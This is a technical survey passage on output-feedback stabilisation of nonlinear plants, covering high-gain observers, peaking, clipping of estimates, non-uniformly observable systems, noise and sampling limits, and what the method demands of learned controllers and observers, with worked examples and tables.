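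The simplest way to guarantee the property is to rule out finite escape, where the state becomes infinite in finite time. Teel and Praly report that Eduardo Sontag had already proved the global result for nonlinear plants without finite escape, under the same type of condition as in the linear case. In such plants, a controller can apply a harmless input for a while, work out the state from the measurements, and then act while the state is still finite. In the cubic plant, the state may escape before the controller can do this. Sontag's *Abstract Regulation of Nonlinear Systems* (1982) also shows that for bilinear plants (linear apart from products of state and input) a stabilising regulator exists exactly when the plant is stabilisable and detectable, and gives an example of a more general plant for which these two conditions are not enough. The 1994 theorem added that full observability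 is not enough either.

Under a weaker assumption, the plant's state may escape to infinity in finite time, but the controller can compute a bound on its size. Praly and Astolfi (2005), in *Global asymptotic stabilization by output feedback under a state norm detectability assumption*, require a function W of the state that, together with the output, bounds |x| and satisfies Ẇ ≤ r(W, u, y) for a known function r. The controller integrates the scalar equation ω̇ = r(ω, u, y). After a finite time, and before any possible escape, a known function of ω and y is at least as large as |x|. The controller uses this bound to limit its input and to set the observer's gain, so that the observer is faster when the state may be large. If the plant is also observable and has a stabilising state feedback, every solution of the closed loop stays bounded and the state converges to zero.

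No such W exists for the cubic plant. The assumption bounds r from above by a function of u and y alone, so W, and therefore the state, stays finite over any finite time in which u and y are bounded. A detectable state norm thus implies unboundedness observability. In 2009, Andrieu and Praly listed as open whether unboundedness observability is enough in place of the norm assumption. They get the norm estimator from input-output-to-state stability, which means roughly that small inputs and outputs eventually force a small state. Krichman, Sontag and Wang prove in *Input-Output-to-State Stability* (1999) that this property is equivalent to the existence of a certain smooth Lyapunov function.

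Suppose V(x, w) is a Lyapunov function for a globally stable loop with plant state x and controller state w. For each x, let ψ(x) be the w that minimises V(x, w). Andrieu and Praly show that, if ψ is regular enough, V(x, ψ(x)) is a Lyapunov function for the plant under the state feedback obtained by setting w = ψ(x). In the repaired version of Kokotović's plant, for example, ψ(x) is x₂ and the Lyapunov function is x₁⁴ + x₂².

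So a successful output feedback of this kind contains a stabilising state feedback, and w acts as an estimate of ψ(x). But combining a stabilising state feedback with an estimator does not guarantee a stable loop, because the designer still has to deal with the cross term that forced the change of observer in Kokotović's plant.

### Inputs that hide the state

A plant that never escapes can still cause trouble if some inputs make its state invisible. Sacchelli, Brivadis and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Output Feedback Stabilization of Non-uniformly Observable Dissipative Systems*, give a small bilinear example:

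ẋ₁ = u − (1 + u)x₂, ẋ₂ = (1 + u)x₁, y = x₂.

The state rotates at speed 1 + u while the input also pushes it along x₁. The feedback u = −x₁ stabilises the system globally, since the rotation doesn't change x₁² + x₂² and the push reduces it at the rate 2x₁². But u = −1 stops the rotation. While the input stays at −1, the output is constant, and two states that differ only in x₁ produce the same output. The controller applies this input whenever its estimate of x₁ equals 1.

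When u is near −1, an observer can still recover x₁ as ẏ/(1 + u), but this magnifies any error in ẏ, by a factor of 100 at u = −0.99. Teel and Praly's proof requires a formula for the state that works under every input, and this system has none.

Inputs that hide the state are common. A constant input u hides the state when the matrix with rows C and CA(u) has determinant zero, where A(u) multiplies the state and C gives the output. In the example the determinant is −(1 + u), so the hiding input is u = −1. *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (Andrieu, Brivadis and colleagues, 2024) states that almost all bilinear plants have constant inputs that hide the state. It also cites a theorem of Gauthier and Kupka that observability under every input generically fails when a plant has no more outputs than inputs.

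In the rotating example, the loop can still converge even though the input u = −1 hides the state. Sacchelli and colleagues use an observer that copies the plant and adds k(y − ŷ) to the estimate of x₂, where ŷ is the predicted output. The squared estimation error then changes at the rate −2k(y − ŷ)², so it never grows, even at u = −1. A plant with this property is called dissipative. Since u = 0 does reveal the state, they prove that the loop converges from any bounded set, provided k is small enough. A small k helps because the control law steers the estimate, and the observer's correction disturbs it. In the running example, by contrast, a faster observer enlarged the safe set.

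One application of the theorem is to a Ćuk converter, a power-electronic circuit with four state variables. Its input is a switching ratio between 0 and 1, and at either extreme the full state cannot be determined from the one measured charge. In simulations with a 12-volt source and a 25-volt target output, the observer converged faster with k = 100 than with k = 1 or k = 10.

### Keeping the state visible

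Without dissipativity, the estimation error can grow while the input makes it undetectable from the measurements, so the controller must keep the state observable. One approach is to perturb the feedback so that the input doesn't stay at a value that makes the state unobservable. According to Andrieu and colleagues, Jean-Michel Coron did this in 1994 with a feedback that varies periodically in time, and proved stability only near the equilibrium. Shim and Teel later alternated between a fixed probing input, which reveals the state, and the stabilising feedback. Their scheme works from any bounded set of initial states, but because the probing never stops, they prove only that the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target.

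In *Output feedback stabilization of non-uniformly observable systems*, Brivadis and Sacchelli (2022) design a controller that stops probing when it is no longer needed. Their plants are linear in the state for each fixed input, and observable at u = 0. The controller first applies u = 0 for a set time while the observer converges, then switches to the feedback. After that, it monitors how well the state can be determined from the measurements under the recent inputs.

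The controller monitors the smallest eigenvalue of the observability Gramian G. For two trajectories whose final states differ by v, vᵀGv is the integral of their squared output difference over a time window. In the rotating example, with a window of length 1, this eigenvalue is 0.079 at u = 0, 0.0008 at u = −0.9 and zero at u = −1. If it falls below a threshold, the controller returns to u = 0 for a while. Near the target the feedback is small, and the system is nearly as observable under small inputs as at u = 0, so the switching stops after finitely many rounds and the state converges. Brivadis and Sacchelli add that the observer and the feedback law still can't be designed separately, because the observer's gains must be chosen after the feedback, the initial set, the mode lengths and the threshold.

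Andrieu and colleagues use sampled feedback instead. At the start of each short period, the controller computes the feedback from the current estimate, then applies a fixed curve scaled to that value until the next period. A flat curve gives ordinary sample-and-hold, which in the rotating example would hold u at −1 for a whole period whenever the sampled estimate of x₁ was 1. With a sloping curve, u only passes through −1. At that moment ẏ is zero, but the second derivative ÿ equals u̇x₁, which still determines x₁ because u̇ is nonzero.

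For plants with analytic equations that satisfy a slightly strengthened form of observability at u = 0, they prove that almost every curve works, making the loop exponentially stable from any chosen bounded set of initial states. Almost all nonlinear plants meet this observability condition. The result requires a controller whose internal state jumps at every period and a state feedback that stabilises exponentially, whereas the classical theorem needs only asymptotic stability.

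### When the input changes the measurement

The switched and sampled schemes both need a plant that is observable at u = 0. Some plants fail this condition because their sensors return a signal only while the actuator is working. Suppose the next state is ax + u plus noise, with a > 1, and the sensor reads ux plus noise. If the initial estimate is zero, the control law u = −Kx̂ applies no input and the sensor returns only noise, so the estimate stays at zero and the state grows without limit.

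*Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) mentions this failure as a degenerate case that randomising the initial estimate may avoid, but is mainly about the separation principle for cost. It changes only the sensor in the LQG problem, so that with one input the measurement is (C₀ + C₁u)x plus noise. A Kalman filter whose gain depends on the input still gives the exact conditional mean of the state. But the error covariance now also depends on the input, and the proof of the LQG theorem requires that it doesn't.

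With a scalar state and two time steps, the part of the expected cost that depends on the first input is

αu² + 2βx̂u + γ/((C₀ + C₁u)² + κ),

where α, β, γ and κ are constants that depend on the plant, the cost weights and the noise. The first two terms are the usual LQG cost, smallest at u = −βx̂/α. The third is the cost of remaining uncertain, and it peaks at u = −C₀/C₁, where the sensor reads nothing but noise. If these two inputs coincide and the sensor is accurate enough, the LQG input is a local maximum of the cost.

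In the scalar example of Sattar and colleagues (dynamics coefficient 0.9, unit cost weights, initial estimate 0.1, C₁ = 2.405), the LQG input is −0.053. If C₀ is chosen so that the sensor gives no information about the state at this input, moving the input by 0.2 in either direction slightly increases the control effort but reduces the sum of that extra effort and the uncertainty term from 0.66 to 0.20. They prove that the optimal input before the last step is in general not an affine function of the estimate. The LQG controller is close to optimal when its input is far from the one at which the sensor gives no information.

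Sattar and colleagues also give a condition meant to keep the Kalman filter's error bounded for any inputs: the plant must be observable through the part of C₀ that is orthogonal to C₁. As stated, this condition is too weak. Let A have rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), with C₀ = (1, 0) and C₁ = (0, 1). The condition holds, but the constant input u = −1 makes the sensor read x₁ − x₂, which carries no information about x₁ + x₂, and the estimation error in that sum doubles at every step. The condition is sufficient if the part of the measurement that doesn't depend on the input has its own sensor channels.

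*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) treats the same problem as a slight variation on LQG, since the problem reduces to LQG when C₁ = 0. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) addresses it with a predictive controller that plans over the estimate and its uncertainty together.

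## Fast observers with saturated control: stability from any chosen bounded set

No continuous output feedback globally stabilises the cubic plant ẏ₁ = y₂, ẏ₂ = y₂³ + u, but for any bounded set of initial states chosen beforehand, some output feedback stabilises it from that set. The second claim follows from a 1994 theorem. Teel and Praly proved that dynamic output feedback, which may have internal variables such as an observer's estimates, can semiglobally stabilise any stabilisable equilibrium of a completely uniformly observable plant. Their proof combines any smooth stabilising state feedback with a fast observer and limits the estimate that reaches the control law. The designer then raises a single observer gain until the loop is stable from the chosen set.

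### What the theorem assumes

A plant is stabilisable here if some smooth state feedback brings it to the equilibrium from every initial state. Teel and Praly add that a semiglobal state feedback is enough. They know of no general test for this property, but it holds for many special classes, such as plants that a change of coordinates and a state feedback make linear everywhere.

A plant is completely uniformly observable if there is one smooth function Φ that recovers the state from finitely many derivatives of the output and the input:

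x = Φ(y, ẏ, …, y⁽ⁿ⁾, u, u̇, …, u⁽ᵐ⁾).

"Uniformly" means that the formula must hold along every solution and for every input. For the cubic plant, Φ is (y, ẏ), and for the pendulum it is the angle and its derivative. The rotating plant from the previous section has no such formula.

Many plants have an input that enters their equations linearly. For these, Teel and Praly cite a criterion of Gauthier and Bornard: the plant is completely uniformly observable if some global change of coordinates χ gives it the form

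χ̇₁ = χ₂ + g₁(χ₁)u, χ̇₂ = χ₃ + g₂(χ₁, χ₂)u, …, χ̇ₙ = F(χ) + gₙ(χ)u, y = χ₁.

The triangular pattern makes the formula easy to find. The output gives χ₁, its derivative gives χ₂ = ẏ − g₁(y)u, and each further derivative gives one more variable. No step divides by anything that depends on u.

The theorem covers plants with one input and one output. The running example has two outputs, but its state can be written with the same kind of formula, since d = ṗ + p for any input.

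### The controller

If Φ contains derivatives of the input u, the controller needs their values. Following Antonio Tornambè, Teel and Praly place a chain of integrators in front of the plant. The controller sets the highest derivative of u, and the integrators produce the lower ones and u itself, so all of these values are available inside the controller. Backstepping, a standard recursive method, converts the original state feedback into one for the plant with its integrators.

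The controller also needs the derivatives of y. It gets them from a high-gain observer, which for a plant with two state variables has the form

dŷ₁/dt = ŷ₂ + 2L(y − ŷ₁), dŷ₂/dt = (model of ÿ) + L²(y − ŷ₁).

Here ŷ₁ estimates the output and ŷ₂ its derivative. The factors 2 and 1 in front of L and L² put both eigenvalues of the error equation at −L, but other factors work as long as the eigenvalues stay stable and scale with L. Estimating more derivatives adds terms in L³, L⁴ and so on. Teel and Praly call the ŷ's "dirty derivatives" of the output, and a larger L makes them more accurate.

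The controller puts these estimates into Φ to get an estimate of the state. If the norm of this estimate exceeds a limit x_max, the controller scales the estimate down to that norm. To find x_max, the designer takes a Lyapunov function V for the state-feedback loop and a level c such that the region V ≤ c contains the chosen set of starting points. The limit x_max is the largest |x| in the bigger region V ≤ c + 1. The proof guarantees that the true state never leaves this bigger region, so any estimate with a norm above x_max must be wrong.

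All of these choices come before the choice of L, and none of them depends on it. Raising L is the last step.

### Why a faster observer needs the limit

A high-gain observer converges quickly, but its derivative estimates can first become enormous, which is called peaking. Suppose the observer above starts with the position wrong by 1 and the speed correct. If the model term is exact, the magnitude of the speed error at time t is L²t·exp(−Lt). At time 1/L it reaches its maximum of L/e, which is about 37 for L = 100 and 368 for L = 1,000. The area under the curve is 1 for every L, so a faster observer makes the peak taller and briefer but doesn't reduce its total push on the plant.

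The effect appears even in a linear loop. In *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, Khalil and Praly (2013) simulate a frictionless mass, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, with the feedback u = −2x₁ − 2x₂ and an observer with eigenvalues at −L and −2L. The mass starts at rest at x₁ = 1, and both estimates start at zero. The loop is stable for every L, by the linear separation principle, but its motion does not approach the motion under state feedback when L increases from 10 to 100.

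This happens because the area of the control pulse stays about the same as L grows. The speed estimate peaks at L/2, which is 50 for L = 100, and the control dips to about −100. The pulse changes the speed by about −2 whatever the value of L, so in the limit the mass moves as if someone had thrown it backwards at speed 2 at the start. When Khalil and Praly limit the control to ±4, the trajectories instead approach those under state feedback as L grows. For L = 100 the control stays at −4 for only about 0.05 time units, so the pulse changes the speed by roughly 0.2. The limit does not alter the state feedback itself, since −2x₁ − 2x₂ reaches at most 3.94 in magnitude on the region they use for the design.

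A kick of fixed size only spoils the transient of a linear loop, but it can make the state of a nonlinear loop escape. In the running example with d(0) = 0, p(0) = −1 and z(0) = 0, there is no disturbance, so the right action is to do nothing. But the estimation error starts at k − 1, and by the condition derived earlier, x escapes when x(0) exceeds (k + 1)/(k − 1).

Suppose d(0) is known to lie between −1 and 1. Since d only decays, it stays in that range, and the controller can use u = −σ, where σ is d̂ clipped to [−1, 1]. The plant is still linear in w = 1/x, with ẇ = w − (u + d), so x escapes exactly when x(0) times the integral of exp(−t)(u + d) exceeds 1. Without clipping, this integral is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which tends to 1 as k grows. With clipping, the control stays at 1 for a time ln(k − 1)/k and then decays at rate k, so the integral is about (1 + ln k)/k, which tends to 0.

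| Observer rate k | First estimate of d (true value 0) | Escape above this x(0), no clipping | Escape above this x(0), d̂ clipped to [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | 1.22 | 3.7 |
| 100 | −99 | 1.02 | 18 |
| 1,000 | −999 | 1.002 | 127 |

With clipping, the safe set grows almost in proportion to k, while without it the set shrinks slightly.

A worse start with |p(0)| and |d(0)| at most 1 is d(0) = 1 and p(0) = −1, because the true disturbance and the clipped control then push in the same direction during the peak. From this start, the clipped loop converges for x(0) up to 2.3, 10.5 and 70 for the three values of k. For large k the limit is close to k/(2 ln(k/2) + 2), so convergence for every x(0) up to 100 requires k of about 1,500.

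Peaking also occurs outside observers, and was known before work on nonlinear observers of this kind began. Sussmann and Kokotović (1991), in *The peaking phenomenon and the global stabilization of nonlinear systems*, studied cascades in which a controllable linear system drives a nonlinear one that is stable on its own. State feedback that gives the linear part very negative eigenvalues makes it settle fast, but its state can first move far from zero and destabilise the nonlinear part. They found that sufficiently slow growth of the nonlinear terms reduces this destabilising effect.

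Khalil and Praly credit a 1992 paper by Farzad Esfandiari and Hassan Khalil, *Output Feedback Stabilization of Fully-Linearizable Systems*, with showing that observer peaking can cause finite escape and that a bounded control law prevents this. The paper grew out of Esfandiari's 1990 thesis. Tornambè's 1992 design did not bound the control. According to Teel and Praly, the region of attraction it guarantees may vanish as the gain goes to infinity, as the margin above 1 does in the unclipped running example.

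### The cubic plant, from a chosen box

The same recipe works for the plant that has no global solution. Take |y₁(0)| ≤ 1 and |y₂(0)| ≤ 1 as the chosen set, with both estimates starting at zero. Under the state feedback u = −y₂³ − y₁ − 2y₂, the speed never exceeds 1 from these starts and the position never exceeds 1.22. Leave some room and clip the speed estimate to [−2, 2]. With σ for the clipped estimate, the controller is

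u = −σ³ − y₁ − 2σ,

and the observer uses σ³ + u as its model of ÿ₁.

While |y₁| is below 1.5 and |y₂| below 2, the control is at most 13.5 in magnitude and the acceleration at most 21.5. The speed therefore takes at least 0.046 time units to rise from 1 to 2, whatever the value of L. The observer has to produce a good estimate within that time.

L = 1,000 is large enough. The speed estimate can first shoot up to about 368, and without clipping the control law would then produce a force of about 50 million units. By time 0.015, the peak contributes less than 0.005 to the speed error. The clipped model is wrong by at most 16, which adds at most 2 × 16/L = 0.032, so the total error is below 0.04. The real speed is at most 1.33 by then. From that time on, the estimate stays inside the clipping range and the model error is at most 12 times the speed error. An observer this fast removes the error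 long before it can move the plant appreciably, and the plant then follows the linear equation that the state feedback was meant to produce.

The guarantee fails not far outside the box. From y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 3, the control cannot push harder than −12 − y₁, while the cubic term starts at 27, so the state escapes to infinity within 0.11 time units whatever L is. To include this starting point, the designer must raise the clipping level first and then L. For initial speeds up to 10, with clipping at 20, the speed could double in about 1/1600 of a time unit, so L has to be in the tens of thousands.

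### How the proof goes

The calculation for the cubic plant follows the general proof, with one time limit that doesn't depend on L and one that shrinks as L grows.

**The error becomes small before the state leaves.** Start in the region V ≤ c. The limit on the estimate bounds what the controller can do wrong, so V needs some minimum time T to climb from c to c + 1, however bad the estimates are. Now scale the errors, multiplying the error in the i-th derivative by Lⁿ⁻ⁱ. The scaled error ε obeys

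ε̇ = LAε + (a bounded term),

where A is a fixed stable matrix. Its initial size is at most of order Lⁿ, and it decays at a rate proportional to L, so it becomes small after a time of order (ln L)/L. For large enough L this is less than T.

Teel and Praly don't count time in their own proof. They use one function for plant and observer together,

U = cV/(c + 1 − V) + μE/(μ + 1 − E), with E = ln(1 + εᵀPε),

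where P is the matrix of a quadratic Lyapunov function for the error and μ is the largest value that E can have at the start. The first fraction becomes infinite as V approaches c + 1. If U decreases, the state cannot reach the edge of the region. The logarithm is what makes this possible, because a peak of size Lⁿ enters U only through ln L, while the decay of the error has the full factor L. For large L the decay wins, and U falls from every starting point until it is below any small level chosen beforehand.

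When U is small, so are V and the scaled error. The proof has now established semiglobal practical stability, meaning that the loop brings every trajectory starting in the set into a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the designer can make that neighbourhood as small as desired by raising L.

The last part of the proof establishes local stability. Close to the equilibrium, the limit on the estimate is inactive and the error can raise V̇ by at most a constant times |ε|. Teel and Praly add a second function, V + √(εᵀPε). The square root falls at a rate proportional to L|ε|, which exceeds that increase when L is large. The quadratic εᵀPε would fall only at a rate proportional to L|ε|², which is too small when ε is close to zero. The theorem therefore requires only asymptotic stability from the state feedback, with no particular rate of convergence. This part of the proof relies on an exact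 model, since the mismatch in the observer has to vanish together with the error. The proof then combines the two functions into one Lyapunov function for the whole loop.

Teel and Praly (1995), in *Tools for Semiglobal Stabilization by Partial State and Output Feedback*, explain the intuition in two phases. At first, the feedback computed from the estimates is meaningless, and the only task is to prevent finite escape. Limiting the control is one of many ways to do this, and a simple one. Once the estimates are good, the loop behaves like the state-feedback loop with a small disturbance, and any state feedback designed with a Lyapunov function tolerates some disturbance.

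The theorem guarantees that a large enough L exists but gives no usable value for it, because the bound depends on constants that nobody computes in practice. In 1994 Teel and Praly called the practical interest of their controller "unclear" because it contains a high-gain observer. A year later they pointed to work by others that had tried controllers of this type in robotics. In applications, engineers raise the gain until the loop behaves well, and measurement noise limits how high they can set it.

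### When the output determines the control but not the state

In their 1995 paper, Teel and Praly drop the requirement that the output reveal the whole state. They require only that the value of the state feedback can be written as a function of y, u and their derivatives. The plant may then contain an internal variable that can't be reconstructed from y and u, provided the control law doesn't use it.

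The state may settle near the equilibrium without converging to it. The observer's model of the highest derivative can no longer be exact, because that derivative may depend on the hidden variable, and the estimation error then shrinks only in proportion to that variable. For example, suppose the hidden variable obeys ż = −z³ under perfect control and the observer error adds a term z/L. The equation ż = −z³ + z/L has resting points at ±1/√L. Raising L brings them arbitrarily close to zero, but a nonzero z never converges to zero. If the hidden variable instead decays exponentially, giving ż = −z + z/L, the extra term is harmless for L above 1. Teel and Praly prove practical stability in general, and full semiglobal stability when the state feedback is also locally exponentially stabilising.

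A feedback of this kind is easiest to find when the plant is minimum phase, meaning that its internal variables settle by themselves while the output stays at zero. Isidori, Teel and Praly (2000), in *A note on the problem of semiglobal practical stabilization of uncertain nonlinear systems*, go beyond that case. A linear example shows the difficulty. In

ż = z + y, ẏ = z + u,

the hidden variable z grows when y is zero. Strong feedback of the output, u = −ky, fails for every positive k, because it overwhelms the term z in the second equation, which is the only trace of z in the measurement. Isidori and colleagues look at the first equation alone and treat y as its input and that term z as its measurement. If a dynamic output feedback can stabilise this smaller plant, they obtain semiglobal practical stability for the full one from y alone. In the example such a feedback is easy to find.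 Their condition is close to unavoidable, too. It holds for every linear plant that is stabilisable and detectable, and for every plant with one integration between input and output that any dynamic output feedback can stabilise.

### Recovering the performance of the state feedback

Stability from a large set does little to determine how the loop reaches the equilibrium. A stronger result is that the trajectories approach those under state feedback as the observer gets faster. Atassi and Khalil (1999) prove this in *A separation principle for the stabilization of a class of nonlinear systems* for plants built around chains of integrators, with a bounded control law and a high-gain observer. If the observer is fast enough, it also recovers the state feedback's asymptotic stability and region of attraction.

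Atassi and Khalil's follow-up, *A Separation Principle for the Control of a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2001), gives the precise statements and also covers loops that converge to a set instead of a point. In the result, S can be any compact part of the region of attraction under state feedback, and Q can be any compact set of initial estimates. For every tolerance there is a minimum observer speed above which the state under output feedback stays within that tolerance of the state under state feedback at all times, from every start in S and every initial estimate in Q. The region of attraction can be any shape, so the result is useful even for a state feedback that works only regionally. Output feedback then keeps as much of the region as the designer wants, short of its boundary.

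In the running example, state feedback gives x(t) = x(0)·exp(−t). From the same initial conditions as in the table above, with x(0) = 1.2, x at late times with clipping is 48% larger than under state feedback for k = 10, 7% larger for k = 100 and 1% larger for k = 1,000. Without clipping, it is 55 times as large for k = 10 and escapes to infinity for k = 100 and k = 1,000.

Khalil and Praly stress that the linear separation principle has no counterpart to the recovery of trajectories. For the frictionless mass, the linear principle guaranteed stability but not the intended motion. With the limit in place, an engineer can tune the state feedback for overshoot or for bounds on some variable, then raise the observer gain until the real loop reproduces the result closely enough. Atassi and Khalil also use the theorem to shorten another proof. Alberto Isidori had analysed a tracking problem with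 the observer included. They only need to study the loop under state feedback, because the theorem extends the result to the loop with the observer.

### Keeping the estimate itself inside a region

Limiting the control protects the plant, but the estimates inside the observer still peak. That becomes a problem if the plant is observable only in part of its state space. Suppose the measured output obeys

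ẏ = x₂ − x₂²/2.

The right-hand side has its maximum, ½, at x₂ = 1. As long as x₂ stays below 1, ẏ determines it through x₂ = 1 − √(1 − 2ẏ). A peaking observer may estimate ẏ as 50, for which the formula has no real value. Clipping the control afterwards can't help, because the control can't be computed without a value for x₂.

Maggiore and Passino's *Output Feedback Control for Stabilizable and Incompletely Observable Nonlinear Systems* replaces the limit on the control with a projection in the observer. If the plant operates with x₂ between 0 and 0.5, its true ẏ lies between 0 and 0.375, and the designer can confine the derivative estimate to the range from −0.1 to 0.4. When the estimate is about to leave its allowed set, the projection removes the outward part of its velocity, so the estimate slides along the edge until the correction term pulls it back in. In the example, x̂₂ then never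 exceeds 0.56.

The allowed set must be convex in the coordinates y, ẏ and so on, and must contain the true values. If it meets these conditions and the outward direction is measured in the metric of the observer's Lyapunov function, the projection preserves the observer's convergence. Maggiore and Passino warn that projecting x̂ onto a convex set in the original state coordinates instead may not preserve it.

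Their observer also works directly in the state coordinates. It needs the derivatives of the map from x to (y, ẏ, …), but no explicit formula for the inverse map Φ. The Teel and Praly controller does need that formula, which may be hard to write down. They obtain regional stability. The region depends on how large a set of states is observable, and it extends to any compact part of the state feedback's region of attraction if the plant is observable everywhere. The method fails if the equilibrium is on the boundary of the observable region, because no neighbourhood of the equilibrium is then safe for the estimate.

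Maggiore and Passino apply the method to a standard model of jet-engine compressors in *A Separation Principle for Non-UCO Systems* (UCO stands for uniformly completely observable). The task is to suppress surge and stall, two instabilities that can damage the compressor, with the pressure rise as the measured output. This plant is not UCO, so the 1994 theorem does not apply. Khalil and Praly's later formulation weakens the observability requirement. They need the formula for the state only on the region of attraction of the state feedback, and the designer can extend the function Φ arbitrarily outside it. A plant whose observable region is smaller than the region of attraction still needs something like the projection.

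More recent observers are designed to avoid the peak. *Low-power peaking-free high-gain observers* (Astolfi, Marconi and colleagues, 2018) puts saturation functions between the observer's stages and keeps the classical design's robustness to errors in the plant equations. The design also addresses a numerical difficulty. A standard high-gain observer for a plant with five state variables contains the factor L⁵, which is ten billion for L = 100. The low-power version contains no power of L above L², which is ten thousand, for a plant of any dimension, and its estimates still converge as fast as the designer chooses.

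## What the fast-observer method requires of learned controllers and observers

The semiglobal theorem of Teel and Praly also gives a design method. The designer needs a plant model in observable form, a smooth state feedback with a proven region of attraction, a bounded set of starting states fixed in advance, and an observer gain that can be raised without limit. The proof also assumes noise-free sensors and a controller that acts continuously in time. Engineers often have most of this when they work from equations, but less of it when they train a controller or observer on data.

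### The model, the region and the gain

If the plant model is a network fitted to recorded motion, the formula that recovers the state from the output and its derivatives comes from differentiating the network. An ordinary training loss does not constrain the network's derivatives.

A learned sensor map can spoil the formula even for a simple plant. Suppose a camera network reads a position x₁ with an error of 0.01·sin(100x₁), so its reading is never off by more than 0.01. With speed x₂, the derivative of the reading is

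ẏ = x₂(1 + cos(100x₁)).

At x₁ = π/100, ẏ is zero whatever the speed, so the formula that recovers x₂ from ẏ divides by zero. The network's worst error in an accuracy test would still be 0.01, but the formula depends on the slope of the error, which here is as large as the slope of the signal. A fast observer follows this ripple in the error, which a slow observer would average out.

Plain inaccuracy in the plant model does less damage. A high-gain observer suppresses any bounded model error, and Khalil and Praly let the designer set the model term to zero when no model is available. The remaining estimation error is proportional to 1/L, where L is the observer gain. The state converges to the equilibrium itself only if the model error also vanishes there, which happens with a fitted network only if its architecture forces it.

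Teel and Praly's theorem requires a state feedback with several continuous derivatives. This rules out ReLU networks but not tanh networks. It is a minor obstacle, because versions of the theorem for chains of integrators need only a local Lipschitz bound. A more serious obstacle is choosing the clipping level for the estimate. The method takes this level from a Lyapunov function V of the state-feedback loop, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually comes with simulated runs and no V. An engineer can clip at the largest state in those runs, but the runs don't prove that the true state stays below this level. A level that is too low also makes the loop fail, as it did in the cubic plant from a starting speed of 3.

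A trained observer also has no adjustable gain. Training sets its convergence rate, so changing the rate means retraining. A recurrent policy that maps measurements directly to torque has no separate estimate to clip.

### Noise puts a ceiling on the gain

In the running example, noise of size μ and frequency ω in the measurement of p appears in the estimate d̂ multiplied by

(k − 1)·√(ω² + 1)/√(ω² + k²).

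The factor is close to 1 for slow noise and close to k − 1 for noise much faster than the observer. With μ = 0.01 and k = 100, fast noise perturbs d̂ by 0.99, which is as large as d.

Without clipping, the swings in d̂ would hardly affect x, because the upward and downward pushes on 1/x cancel. But clipping, which protects against peaking, destroys this cancellation. When d is 1, d̂ swings between about 0 and 2, and clipping to [−1, 1] cuts off the upper half of the swing. The clipped estimate averages 0.68, so on average the control cancels only about two thirds of the disturbance.

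The third column below gives the resulting escape threshold for fast sinusoidal noise of size 0.01 in p, with d(0) = 1 and a perfect initial estimate. The last column gives the earlier noise-free thresholds for the worst start, for comparison.

| Observer rate k | Noise in d̂ | x escapes above this x(0): noise, perfect first estimate | x escapes above this x(0): no noise, worst first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
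| 10 | 0.09 | 990 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 2.1 | 70 |

At k = 1,000 the clipped estimate is nearly a square wave, and its average follows only 6% of d. The threshold is 2.1, barely above the 2 that the plant reaches with no control. A fast observer fails because of noise and a slow one because of its initial error, so no k makes the loop safe from every x(0) up to 20. The best k, near 90, makes it safe only up to about 10.

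The same trade-off holds for high-gain observers in general. Take the two-variable observer with both eigenvalues at −L, a model error of at most δ and measurement noise of at most μ. Once the peak has passed, the speed error is at most

2δ/L + 0.74μL.

A faster observer reduces the first term but increases the second. The best gain, L = 1.65·√(δ/μ), leaves an error of up to 2.4·√(δμ), so halving that bound takes a sensor with a quarter of the noise. For the cubic plant with speeds up to 1, a gain of L = 1,000 kept the speed error below 0.04. At that gain, noise alone can push the error past 0.04 once μ exceeds about 0.00005, even though the position varies by about 1.

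Each further derivative the observer estimates amplifies the noise more. Ahrens and Khalil, in *High-Gain Observers in the Presence of Measurement Noise*, show that for a chain of r variables with observer gain L and noise level μ, the error is at most c₁/L + c₂μLʳ⁻¹, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the plant and the design. The L that minimizes this bound is of order μ^(−1/r), and the minimum is of order μ^(1/r). For a chain of five, cutting that minimum tenfold requires 100,000 times less sensor noise. Their stability result is also weaker than the noise-free one. If the noise is below some threshold and L is not too large, the loop stays bounded and settles near its target, but the noise level limits how near.

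*Observer-based Differentiators for Noisy Signals* (2025) works through an example in which a high-gain differentiator estimates the derivative of a noisy signal. The true derivative lies between 4 and 6, and the noise has size 0.04 and frequency 60 radians per second. After tuning, the differentiator has an error bound of 0.49, about twelve times the size of the noise.

Ahrens and Khalil reduce the conflict by switching the observer's gain. The gain is high while the gap between measured and predicted output is large, and low afterwards. In a simulated DC motor, it drops from 2,000 to 100 once the gap has stayed below 0.05 for 0.15 seconds. The delay matters because the derivative estimates may still be peaking when the output estimate already looks good. Switching would also help in the running example, because the initial error and the noise cause errors at different times. The noise bound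 for the lower gain still limits the final accuracy.

### Sampling

Astolfi, Marconi and colleagues (2016) list noise, peaking and a more demanding digital implementation as drawbacks of a high gain L. The simplest program for an observer updates the estimate once per period h by adding h times its rate of change. This multiplies an error that should decay as exp(−Lt) by 1 − hL at each step, so the error grows if hL exceeds 2. L must therefore stay below 100 at 50 updates per second and below 2,000 at 1,000 updates per second.

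Smaller computing steps between measurements remove this numerical limit, but they add no information about the plant. In the running example, with x(0) = 100, d = 1 and the clipped estimate at −1, the state escapes after 0.005 time units. If the controller waits longer than that to update, its first correction comes too late.

Learned sensor maps make both limits tighter. If a camera network processes 30 frames per second and its angle estimates can be off by 0.01 radians, a speed computed from two successive frames can be off by 0.6 radians per second. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the estimate.

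### Why steep policies need faster observers

The required accuracy of the estimate depends on the policy. Let G be the policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to the speed, so that a speed error of 0.1 can change the control by up to 0.1G. If the loop tolerates a control error of up to m before V stops decreasing, model error alone requires L to be at least 2Gδ/m. Doubling G therefore doubles the required L, and since both multiply the noise, the noise in the control can become four times as large.

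Teel and Praly's proof has the same structure. Their lower bound on L contains a term proportional to how strongly an estimation error changes the closed loop's motion, and this sensitivity grows with the slope of the control law.

With the best L, the control error can still reach 2.4·G·√(δμ), so the bound stays within the tolerance only if

G ≤ 0.41·m/√(δμ).

For δ = 1, m = 1 and μ = 0.01, the limit on G is 4.1. If the sensor noise is a hundred times smaller, the limit rises to 41.

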